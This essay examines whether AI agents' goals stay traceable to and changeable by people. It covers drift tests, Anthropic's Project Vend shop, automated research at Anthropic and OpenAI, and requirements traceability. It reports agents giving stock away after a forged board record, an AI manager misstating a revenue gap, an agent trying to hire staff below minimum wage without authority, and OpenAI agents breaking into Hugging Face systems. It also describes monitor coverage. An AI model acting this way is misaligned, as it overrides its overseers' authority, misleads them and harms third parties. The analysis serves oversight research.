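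A drift score measures whether an agent kept the goal it was given, not whether that goal was worth keeping. If a hospital exists to treat the sick, the manager who wrote the insurance rule has already moved away from its mission. An agent that followed the rule would show no drift even though the hospital had drifted, and a more reliable agent would apply the rule more thoroughly. Many people would prefer an agent that objected to it.

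### Who can change an agent's goal

Resistance to pressure is a problem if it also makes an agent resist the people in charge. Menon and colleagues tested this by letting an agent pursue profit for 15 quarters and then changing the goal in its system prompt to cutting emissions. In a separate test, they left the system prompt unchanged but added a user message that contradicted it.

| Model | Adopted a new goal written into its system prompt | Kept its assigned goal when a user contradicted it |
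|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Yes | Always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both versions | Yes | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | No | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually | More often than the standard version |
| Qwen3-235B | No | More often than any model except the two GPT models |

An organisation needs agents that follow a rewritten system prompt but don't simply obey the latest message. If an agent ignores the new prompt, managers can lose the ability to change its goal and not notice, because the prompt they control states one goal while the agent pursues another. If it obeys whichever message came last, anyone who can write to it can change its goal.

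The test of rewritten goals was rather harsh. The researchers edited the original instructions without announcing the change, so the agent saw a long record of its own work toward profit, with no explanation of the new goal. A clear announcement might have worked better. The test of contradictory messages is also open to interpretation, because a user may sometimes have the authority to give new instructions. In a real business, the agent would have to know which users have that authority.

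### A shop with an AI manager

In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a version of Claude, which they named Claudius, run a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose products, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. People chose its main goal. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the system prompt, which told Claudius that its task was to "generate profits" by stocking popular products. Claudius lost money, partly because Anthropic's employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss.

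Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company used newer models and added another AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to manage Claudius. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes Cash's job as defining business goals and approving strategies. Cash had a tool for setting objectives, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back to Cash.

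This gave the shop a short goal hierarchy. People had decided that it should make a profit, Cash turned that goal into targets, and Claudius tried to meet them. In one message, Cash congratulated Claudius on revenue of $408.75, or 208 per cent of target. Cash also put revenue for the quarter at $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, when it was actually $12,350.80.

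The target in that message was revenue, but the people who set up the shop had asked for profit. Chin and colleagues expect AI planning tools to favour short-term proxies of this kind. Cash also prohibited margins below 50 per cent, so profit should have risen with revenue as long as customers did not get refunds.

After Cash took over, discounts fell in number by about 80 per cent and free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic did not publish the amounts, so the net effect is unclear, but the changes could have left the shop worse off.

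| | Before: number | Before: cost | After: number | After: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts of $2 | 100 | $200 | 20 | $40 |
| Refunds of $10 | 10 | $100 | 30 | $300 |
| **Total** | | **$300** | | **$340** |

The manager in this example has cut discounts by 80 per cent, as intended, but the shop gives away more money. This can happen without anyone cheating. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them behave like a friend who wants to be nice, and a model with that tendency can give refunds instead of discounts.

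The shop did improve. Loss-making weeks became rare, and it expanded to New York and London. Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of Cash, because Anthropic had also made other changes. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and check prices with a web browser. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that made Claudius research costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which tied each quote back to the aim of making money.

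Cash was a poor check because it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. The two sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence", until people rewrote their prompts. An organisation that uses one AI agent to review another's goals can easily make the same mistake, because giving the agents different roles doesn't make their judgements independent.

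### How much people intervened

People did much more than choose the shop's goal. They stacked shelves, delivered goods and controlled payments, so Claudius could not buy anything without asking them. They also stopped several bad decisions. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, Cash was ready to lock in 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, tried to hire a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

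Claudius also misunderstood who was in charge. During a vote on a name for the AI chief executive, an employee claimed that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it without evidence. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had become the actual chief executive. The project's overseers had to restore Cash to the job.

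Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system in their newsroom, where they found ways to get free goods. Joanna Stern wrote in December 2025 that one reporter forged a record of a board meeting, which purported to suspend Cash's authority and the shop's pursuit of profit. The agents discussed the document, accepted it and began giving the stock away. The forgery was a false trace of a board decision, and the agents needed a way to check whether the board had made it.

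Project Vend gives stronger evidence of how agents behave among real customers than a simulation would, but it involved only one business, whose staff and customers often tried to trick the agents. It is weak evidence about lasting drift because people kept changing the models, tools and prompts. Those changes show that people could still change the goal. The shop was also small enough for its overseers to notice when Claudius appointed the wrong chief executive.

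### Drift caused by dividing the work

AI developers increasingly divide work between agents, as organisations do between departments. One agent might search for evidence while another checks the answer. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent can put its own role ahead of the overall task. A checker that accepts only answers beyond doubt may keep rejecting a good one. Each rejection is reasonable for a checker, but it no longer helps finish the task, and the other agents spend time and computing power on further searches.

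The description draws on the organisational theorists James March and Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1958 about how organisations break large goals into smaller ones. It defines drift more narrowly than the fund experiments do. In this sense of drift, the system may never adopt a rival goal, and the damage is mostly wasted effort.

The paper proposes adding an agent trained specifically to steer the others back toward the overall goal as they work. This training could make it more useful than Cash, an ordinary model given the role of manager. The steering agent would still need an accurate statement of the overall goal, which is harder to provide for running an organisation than for answering a question.

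### What it means for Claude to lead research

AI companies now use far larger groups of agents in their own laboratories. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This figure does not measure the share of the company's research goals that Claude chooses.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic used its own models to estimate the levels from internal records such as Slack messages.

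AL5 is the only level at which the AI system would identify the problem itself and decide what work was needed. Anthropic says Claude has not reached this level in any of the work measured, as The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports. The 26 per cent therefore measures how much of the work Claude does after receiving a prompt.

Claude still sets some goals at AL4. A researcher might ask it to find out why a new model handles long documents badly and fix the problem. Claude might then decide to test three explanations, write 200 questions about long documents, and treat a higher score on them as success. The researcher proposed the higher goal, but Claude proposed the operational goals and the proxy. If the questions are too easy, the score could rise while the problem remains. Whether those lower goals are human-derived depends on whether the supervisor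 understands them well enough to endorse or change them, which the 26 per cent figure doesn't measure.

The scale can also fail to show where the higher goal came from. Suppose the researcher asks Claude on Monday what to work on, accepts its first suggestion, and assigns it that task on Tuesday. Tuesday's work could count as AL4 because a person wrote the prompt. A laboratory whose researchers approved every idea Claude proposed might never reach AL5, because a person would still be involved each time.

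Anthropic's other figures show how little of this work people can examine closely. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform. Automated monitors screened more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked roughly one in 47,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and only about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person. These numbers don't measure endorsement directly, because the monitors mostly look for dangerous behaviour and researchers also review their own agents' results. Still, given these numbers, people are unlikely to knowingly endorse most of the small goals that agents set along the way.

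According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future in which AI does far more of the work but people keep "directional control", and the company sees itself on that path. The Decoder also reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck there. People could keep choosing strategic goals while having less and less time to check whether the work still serves those goals.

### OpenAI's claim about priorities

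OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) makes a more direct claim about goals, stating that "people still set our research priorities". It adds that people judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release systems. Judging ideas is a form of endorsement, and being able to pause a system is part of changeability. The word "set" is less clear, because people can set a priority by thinking of it themselves or by approving a suggestion.

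The best supporting evidence is OpenAI's breakdown of its coding agents' output into Epoch AI's six categories of research work: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output in every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the tokens.

Tokens are a poor measure of influence over goals, because a decision takes far fewer words than the work that follows. If an agent wrote a 500-token research plan and then 199,500 tokens of code to carry it out, planning would make up 0.25 per cent of its output, even though the agent had chosen the whole direction. The figure is consistent with OpenAI's claim, but it would be about the same if researchers routinely adopted plans written by agents.

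OpenAI also reports that, over the previous six months, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is good evidence that people still steer long tasks, but it doesn't show what they changed. An intervention could redirect the research or just fix a broken file.

The strongest evidence that people can still change course is OpenAI's response after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. In August it placed further restrictions on its model Astra. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to this kind of work on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but increased use by other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. People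 had changed which models the laboratory worked on, but the total amount of work stayed nearly the same. OpenAI concludes that computing power will move to other uses when new controls appear, so slowing research as a whole would require restricting more than one model.

### What an outside investigation found

Both companies were describing themselves, so METR's investigation carries extra weight. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remain in control and mostly use AI as a research assistant. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

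Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The faster pace gives people less time to examine each goal before the next decision. But it doesn't show who proposed the goals, and people can control research while taking many of their ideas from a model.

Outsiders can check only part of the investigation. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that the company removed a lot from the published report, arguing that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would help others go faster. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees'.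 These evaluators could investigate the origin of research goals directly by sampling projects and finding out who first proposed each one, what alternatives people considered, and whether anyone rejected a suggestion from Claude.

Such records will matter more if OpenAI meets its next target. By March 2028 it hopes to have an automated researcher that can generate research questions as well as run experiments, according to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*. OpenAI's researchers could still set the priorities by choosing among those questions, even if the system wrote all of them.

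## How software engineers trace a goal to its source

Finding out who first proposed a goal is easier if somebody wrote it down at the time, and software engineers have tried to keep such records for decades. A large system can have thousands of requirements, which are statements of what it must do, and an engineer who wants to change one needs to know why it is there. For example, a hospital's booking system might have to keep cancelled appointments on file for two years. Before deleting that rule, an engineer should be able to trace it back to the person who asked for it and forward to the code that carries it out. Engineers call this requirements traceability. It is the most developed practice for linking goals to their origins, but the link back to people has always been its weakest part.

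### The link back to people

The classic study is Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein's *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (1994). Over a year they gathered evidence from more than 100 practitioners, with between nine months and 30 years of experience, and reviewed more than 100 tools. They ran focus groups at five sites of a British company, sent out two rounds of questionnaires, and sat in on workshops to compare what people said with what the final documents contained.

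Traceability has two parts, which meet at the requirements specification, the document that fixes what a system must do. Forward tracing follows a requirement into designs, code and tests, while backward tracing follows it to the conversations and arguments that produced it. Tools mostly supported forward tracing, but most of the problems that practitioners blamed on poor traceability came from poor backward tracing. Finkelstein had already remarked in *Tracing Back from Requirements* (1991) that people seldom discussed backward tracing. Mucha, Kaufmann and Riehle (2024) reviewed 77 articles on it from 1992 to 2022 and concluded that it had still received much less research than forward tracing.

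The most common complaint Gotel and Finkelstein heard was that engineers couldn't find or reach the people behind a requirement. Documents were often out of date or written for somebody else, so engineers had to ask those people directly. Sometimes office politics kept engineers from knowing who the source was, and sometimes people had changed jobs. A list of contributors on the document's front page didn't help much. Small projects had less trouble because everyone knew who was responsible for what. In projects split between several teams, finding the source could be impossible.

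These are practitioners' reports from the early 1990s, but they describe real projects inside organisations. In goal-setting, the equivalent of the specification is a strategy document. Linking a target to that document is easy, as it was at Wells Fargo, but it is harder to find out who argued for the strategy, what they expected from it and whether they would still defend it. The source may also be a large group, as when developers base rules for AI systems on the recorded views of members of the public.

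### When subgoals add up to a higher goal

In *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001), the computer scientist Axel van Lamsweerde describes how engineers ask "why?" about a goal to find the higher goal behind it, and "how?" to find the subgoals that would achieve it. The answers form a hierarchy that connects strategic aims to technical requirements, and engineers can also record who owns each goal. This approach is more demanding than simply linking two goals, because a link doesn't show that one serves the other.

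A later paper by van Lamsweerde, *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, gives an exact rule for when a set of subgoals correctly refines a parent goal. Let G be the parent, G₁ to Gₙ the subgoals, and A the stated assumptions about the setting. The symbol ⊨ means that whenever everything on its left is true, what stands on its right is true as well. The rule has three conditions:

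- Completeness: G₁, …, Gₙ, A ⊨ G. The subgoals and assumptions together guarantee the parent goal.
- Consistency: G₁, …, Gₙ, A ⊭ false. They can all be true at once.
- Minimality: if any one subgoal is removed, the rest no longer guarantee G.

In one of van Lamsweerde's examples, a train must move from one block of track to the next, and this goal is split into two subgoals. The signal for the next block must eventually turn to "go", and a train on its block with the signal at "go" must eventually move forward. A checking program showed that these were not enough by finding a sequence of events in which the train returned to the previous block instead. The missing subgoal is that the train stays on its block until it moves to the next one. People reading the original two subgoals would probably have taken this for granted.

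Some assumptions are about how people will behave. Software can open a train's doors at the right station, but it can't make the passengers get off. Engineers have to write down the assumption that passengers will get off, because without it they can't show that the train takes people to their destinations.

The same method can be used to test targets that a language model proposes. A requirement is pertinent if the argument that at least one goal will be met relies on it, so managers can ask which existing goal needs the new target. The test covers only the goals they have listed, so a target can pass even if it damages something nobody wrote down.

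### From values to requirements

Van Lamsweerde's method gives little guidance on where the highest goals come from. In *Translating Values into Design Requirements*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2013) proposed a hierarchy in which designers turn values into norms for a particular setting, then turn those norms into design requirements. Designers can also start from a requirement and ask what they are pursuing it for.

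A value can lead to different requirements depending on how people understand it. In *Design for values*, van de Poel (2024) gives the example of privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control, users need a way to choose who sees their data and to change their minds later. A third view is that information should go only where people find it appropriate, so a doctor may see a medical record but an employer may not.

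None of these follows logically from the word "privacy". *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from the European farming-technology project IoF2020, describes the relationship between the levels as translation, not deduction. Engineers can use Van Lamsweerde's rule to check whether requirements achieve a norm, but somebody has to choose the norm. If a language model makes that choice, an organisation's purpose can change even if its mission statement stays the same. A trace should therefore record who decided what the value meant.

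It should also record their reasons. As van de Poel points out, some people think it important to treat others differently because of their race or sex, but that doesn't make discrimination valuable. Tracing a goal to something a person really wanted shows that the goal is human-derived, but the organisation may still have good reason to reject it.

### A hospital's target for shorter calls

An imaginary hospital shows how these methods fit together. It values timely care and runs a telephone line on which nurses decide who needs to be seen urgently. Its managers translate the value into a norm that a doctor should see every caller with an urgent condition within four hours, and they set three subgoals.

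1. A nurse answers every call within 10 minutes.
2. The nurse recognises any urgent condition and books the caller in within 30 minutes of answering.
3. A doctor sees the caller within three hours of the booking.

These add up to at most three hours and 40 minutes, assuming callers wait for an answer and come in when a nurse tells them to. With enough staff, the hospital can achieve all three at once. It needs all three, because a hospital that answered promptly but never recognised an emergency would fail.

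Callers now wait more than 10 minutes, so the operations manager gives a language model the call records and asks for a solution. The proposed solution is to cut the average call from eight minutes to six. Shorter calls free nurses sooner, so callers wait less and urgent cases reach a doctor earlier. A trace that recorded only these links would make the target look well founded.

The model's argument depends on the unstated assumption that nurses can save two minutes per call and still recognise every urgent condition. To test it, the head nurse listens to 100 recorded calls. Ninety are simple calls that take six minutes each and could safely take five. The other ten take 26 minutes each because the caller is confused or needs an interpreter, and a nurse needs at least 20 of those minutes to tell whether the condition is urgent.

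current average = (90 × 6 + 10 × 26) / 100 = 8 minutes

lowest safe average = (90 × 5 + 10 × 20) / 100 = 6.5 minutes

The assumption is false. Nurses could reach an average of six minutes only by ending some calls before they knew whether the caller was in danger, so the target is inconsistent with the second subgoal. A target of seven minutes would be consistent with that subgoal but still wouldn't protect patients, because nurses could leave the simple calls at six minutes and cut the complicated ones to 16, which gives an average of seven.

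The head nurse also notices that 30 of the simple calls were only about changing an appointment. If clerks took those on another line, nurses would save 180 of the 800 minutes they now spend on every 100 calls, nearly as much as the 200 minutes the model's target would have saved. But the average length of the nurses' remaining calls would rise from eight minutes to about 8.9, so a manager judged by that average would have a reason to reject the better solution.

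The hospital adopts it and writes this trace:

| Part of the trace | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Clerks on a separate line take all calls about changing appointments |
| Higher goal | A nurse answers every call within 10 minutes, so that urgent cases reach a doctor within four hours |
| People | The head nurse proposed it. The medical director approved it on 3 March and can end it |
| Reason | Nurses spend 180 of every 800 minutes on these calls |
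| Assumptions | Callers choose the right line, and clerks pass on anyone who sounds unwell |
| Evidence | 100 recorded calls, 30 of them only about appointments |
| Rejected alternative | A language model's target of six minutes per call, because nurses need an average of at least 6.5 to recognise urgent conditions |
| Review date | 3 June, or at once if a clerk misses an urgent case |

The entry for people lists separately who proposed the goal, who endorsed it and who can change it, which covers all three senses of "human-derived". A line on the rejected alternative is useful because someone may ask the model the same question next year and get the same answer.

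No real hospital can guarantee anything for every caller. If it meets each of the three subgoals for 95 per cent of the relevant callers, and the failures are independent, only about 86 per cent of urgent callers (0.95³) get all three. For goals like these, which people can meet to varying degrees, van Lamsweerde describes a weaker version of the rule. Engineers mark each subgoal as helping or harming the parent goal and judge whether the result is acceptable. This suits most organisations better than a proof, but it leaves more room for wishful thinking.

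### Why control takes more than a record

People can lack control over a goal even when its trace is complete. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions that help explain why. They wrote mainly about weapons that choose their own targets and drew on a theory of when people are responsible for their actions.

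Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Their tracing condition requires that people can always trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. A record of that link is not enough, because the person must also understand what the system can do and accept that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

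These conditions can usefully be applied to an organisation's targets, though this stretches them a little. Suppose the hospital had adopted the seven-minute target and documented it thoroughly. Over the next few years its patients grow older, and complicated calls rise from 10 to 20 per cent of the total. The lowest safe average is now eight minutes. The documents still describe the original decision correctly, but the target now works against the reason it was adopted. Unless somebody notices and changes the target, the hospital fails the tracking condition.

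The hospital could fail the tracing condition on the first day. If the medical director signed without knowing how nurses would shorten their calls, the document would lead only to someone who hadn't understood the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" but doesn't have enough information or options to be in control. A manager who approves 40 AI-generated goals in a morning is in much the same position.

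The tracking condition is close to changeability, and the tracing condition is close to knowing endorsement. Neither requires a person to have thought of the goal first, which supports the view that origin is the weakest of the three guarantees. A small clinic might satisfy both conditions without paperwork if the head nurse understood every target and changed those that stopped working. Records matter more as an organisation grows, because outsiders and new staff can't rely on one nurse's memory. But a language model may have made up the recorded reason after the decision.

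### Whether traces help the people who use them

The best experimental evidence comes from Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed (2015), in *Do Developers Benefit from Requirements Traceability When Evolving and Maintaining a Software System?* They gave 71 participants real maintenance tasks from two software projects, and provided links between requirements and code for only half the tasks. Participants sketched their solutions on paper so programming skill would matter less. With the links, they worked 24 per cent faster on average and produced 50 per cent more correct solutions.

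This is strong evidence that accurate links help individuals change software. It is weaker evidence about goal-setting, because the links ran forward from requirements to code, the part of traceability that already worked fairly well, and because they helped with a task that has a right answer. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on whether managers choose better goals, or drift less from old ones, when they can see where those goals came from.

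The participants also received ready-made links, which many projects lack. Researchers have tried using language models to recover missing links from project documents. In *Requirements Traceability Link Recovery via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tobias Hey and colleagues (2025) used a search to find requirements that were likely to be related, then had a model judge each pair. On six standard datasets, the method could outperform earlier ones. Dominik Fuchß and colleagues (2025) tested a similar system, *LiSSA*, on links between several kinds of documents, software models and code. It beat the best earlier methods on tasks involving code, but they concluded that such systems were not yet good enough for practical use. Newer language models may do better.

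A single accuracy figure can make such tools look more reliable than they are. In an invented example, an organisation has 200 operational goals and 20 strategic ones, which makes 4,000 possible pairs, and 200 of these are real links. A tool reports 320 links, of which 160 are real. It has classified 95 per cent of all pairs correctly, but half of the links it reports are false and it has missed a fifth of the real ones. Somebody has to check all 320 reported links, and doing so won't reveal the 40 that are missing.

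The tool recovers links by comparing texts, so it can find that a target for shorter calls resembles an aim of timely care, but it can't establish whether anyone adopted the target for that reason. Higher accuracy wouldn't remove this limitation. If the original conversation left no written evidence, the tool has nothing to recover.

### A shared record for people and AI systems

It would be better to record goals as people form them. In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) propose an explicit, lasting record of goals that both people and AI systems would use. The researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI tools for offices. They argue that an AI system often has a worker's request but not the reason for it, which a colleague could usually guess or ask about.

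The record would answer seven questions about each goal: what outcome people want, who is responsible, who else is involved, when the work should happen, where it takes place, why the goal matters and how people will achieve it. "Why" links a goal to the higher goals it serves, and "how" links it to its subgoals. One activity can serve several goals, so the links can form a network rather than a simple tree. The record would also keep a history of changes and show whether people stated each goal or a system proposed it.

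AI systems would help to fill it in by inferring goals from documents, messages and meetings. This is reasonable because people can overlook their own objectives. Molinaro and colleagues cite research from 2008 in which people asked to list their objectives left out many that they later recognised as important, including in strategic decisions. But records of the past may not show what someone wants to happen next. Molinaro and colleagues therefore want systems to offer inferred goals as candidates for people to revise, and don't think an inferred goal should automatically have the same standing as one that its owner has endorsed.

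Ownership of a goal may affect whether people act on it, as well as who is accountable for it. In a 2026 experiment, people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on goals written by AI, although the AI's goals were equally relevant and better worded. This evidence is about individuals, but an organisation can order its staff to pursue a goal they feel no attachment to.

Nobody has yet tested the proposal in an organisation. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that an AI agent can have an accurate record of its goal and still act against it, as agents did in the simulated investment fund. They also worry that managers could use the record to monitor workers or dictate their goals, which would give staff a reason to write down only safe ones. The seven questions also leave out what has to be true for a goal to serve the one above it. The hospital could have answered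 all seven well for its target of shorter calls, because the problem was in an unstated assumption.

### The cost of keeping traces current

The most practical objection to tracing goals this way is that people won't keep it up. Gotel and Finkelstein found that managers treated backward tracing as an optional extra and gave it too little time and staff. The people who had to write the records often didn't benefit from them. Interest also faded once the client had signed the specification, although requirements kept changing afterwards. Even well-organised information could be out of date, and an outdated trace is arguably worse than none, because readers may trust it.

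The links can be worth the effort if people use them often enough. Suppose a task takes an hour and links reduce that by 24 per cent, or about 14 minutes. If making and maintaining the links takes 72 hours, the team recovers that time after 300 tasks, or sooner if the benefit of fewer mistakes is counted. A software team might reach 300 tasks in a few months, but a board that revises its strategy once a year never will, so the case for tracing strategic goals has to rest on the harm a bad goal can do.

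Organisations can reduce the burden by tracing fewer goals in full. Van Lamsweerde observes that higher-level goals tend to be more stable, since a requirement is only one way of achieving the goal above it, so a full record for a dozen strategic goals would need little upkeep. Operational goals could have a line or two each, with more for those that affect safety, pay or people's rights. This would not be enough where AI agents set thousands of small goals a day, because people can probably examine only a sample of them.

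Higher goals can also become outdated. Van de Poel describes how new values emerge and existing ones change in meaning. People objected to Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, even when it wasn't recording, which forced designers to consider privacy in physical space as well as data privacy. A scheduled review may come too late to catch such changes. A review date works better alongside a condition, taken from the assumptions, that triggers an earlier review, such as complicated calls rising above 15 per cent.

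Gotel and Finkelstein recommend that people write down some information while they are making a decision, because they will forget the context. The same people can supply the rest later, when somebody has a specific question and the answer can take account of what has happened since. This keeps the written part short, but it only works if the organisation keeps track of who made the decision and how to reach them. If a language model wrote the original reasoning, anyone who questions it later will get a newly generated answer, possibly from a different model. A person who took part in the decision therefore needs to understand the reasoning well enough to explain it.

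## Rules for AI systems drawn from recorded public input

A trace is harder to keep when a rule comes from hundreds of people, because nobody can ask each of them what they meant. Three projects have tried to base rules for language models on recorded public views. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, trained a model in 2023 on principles written by ordinary Americans. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) interviewed people about their values and linked the results in what they call a moral graph. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains how the company used public input to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

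These projects provide evidence about rules for AI systems, not about organisations' goals. But an organisation that wanted to derive its goals from many people would have to take similar steps.

| | Collective Constitutional AI | Moral graph | OpenAI's exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 American adults | 500 Americans | About 1,000 people in 19 countries |
| What they did | Wrote statements and voted on them | Talked to a chatbot and judged short stories | Ranked four responses to a prompt |
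| What decided the outcome | Agreement across opinion groups | Judgements about which value is wiser | Gaps between people's rankings and the Spec |
| Who worded the rules | Researchers | GPT-4, with changes by participants | Researchers and a reasoning model |
| Effect at publication | An experimental model | No trained model | Planned changes to the Spec |

### From 1,127 statements to a constitution

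In Constitutional AI, a training method developed at Anthropic, a model compares responses against a written list of principles, and developers use those comparisons to train a model. Huang and colleagues wanted the public to supply the list. Their sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and geography, but they screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers wrote 21 starter statements as examples for the first participants, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Participants normally had to cast 30 votes before adding their own statements.

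Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275. Most of the grounds for removal were uncontroversial, such as duplication, nonsense and abuse. But the researchers also dropped requests that this kind of training couldn't fulfil, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity, regardless of how many people might have supported them.

Software then sorted participants into two opinion groups according to their votes, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

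score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose group A contains 65 per cent of the participants. One statement wins over 98 per cent of group A and 70 per cent of group B, so 88 per cent of everyone agrees with it, but its score is only 0.69. Another wins over 86 and 85 per cent. Slightly fewer people agree with it overall, but it scores 0.73. The effective threshold was 0.723, so only the second statement would get in. (The percentages are invented.)

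*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The formula partly answers the objection, since a large group can't get a statement adopted if a small one rejects it. Its weakness is that a rule that matters a great deal to one group fails if the other is lukewarm. The researchers, not the public, set the threshold, and they chose it to produce 95 distinct ideas because Anthropic's constitution contained 95.

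They then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for comparing responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The new version is a weaker demand because a model can meet it by choosing the less rude of two rude responses. The researchers published the anonymised data and showed how they had merged the statements, so an outsider can still trace a principle to what people wrote.

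Once a model has been trained on the public's principles, nobody can tell which principle produced which response. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested and did about equally well in language and maths. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. This is good evidence that the public's list as a whole changed the model, but the researchers had no direct measure of how closely the model followed any one principle. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and evaluating such constitutions, noted that this was still an open question. Participants also hadn't settled what should happen when two principles conflict, so that was left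 to the model.

The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research to Claude's constitution. The principle encourages respect for disability rights.

### From a personal story to a value

Klingefjord and colleagues at the Meaning Alignment Institute thought that statements like "The AI should be fun" were too vague to guide a model. They adopted the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that values are criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open, which is merely instrumental, and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, which reflects a value.

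Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT: a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, a parent's about how to make a child do homework, or one about what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asked the participant what a good response should take into account. If the participant answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked about a time they had lived by that value, or about someone they admired for it and what that person had paid attention to. It then wrote a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could correct. About 97 per cent of participants reached this stage.

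The software also checked whether an existing card captured the same value. If so, the participant saw that card and rated how well it fitted. In a later check, 95 per cent felt that their merged card represented them well. The process produced 85 distinct values.

### How participants judged wisdom

Under the paper's definition, one value is wiser than another in a given situation if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second there. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the old one or balance it against something else. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who had moved from one value to another, and each participant judged whether the characters in three of these stories had become wiser.

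In a story about motivation, the narrator used to believe in discipline but often felt exhausted. After a chat with a friend about astronomy, the narrator read for hours without effort and concluded that curiosity was the better guide. The researchers added a link from discipline to curiosity for situations involving motivation if most participants who judged such a change agreed that the person had become wiser. They collected 100 links.

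To find the strongest values in each situation, they used PageRank, a method invented for ranking web pages. In simplified form, every value starts with one point and passes 85 per cent of its score to the value that people judged wiser. Suppose participants judge patience wiser than each of three other values, and honesty wiser than patience:

patience = 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55

honesty = 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 ≈ 4.02

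Honesty ranks first although people compared it directly with only one of its four rivals, which it beat. This ranking is reasonable only if a value that is wiser than a second is also wiser than any value the second beats. Klingefjord and colleagues found some support for this over a single step.

PageRank was intended to help relevant experience count. Among participants who had considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in about 13 of 60 conversations with them. It rose in the ranking as more people took part, whereas ranking by direct votes would have moved it down slightly. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one topic.

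The stories are a more serious weakness. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. A story about someone who drifted between hobbies until discipline helped them finish something might have persuaded just as many people to reverse the link. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's bias could matter and leave the question to later work. A simple test would be to show a random half of participants the reverse story.

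### What happened to one participant's value

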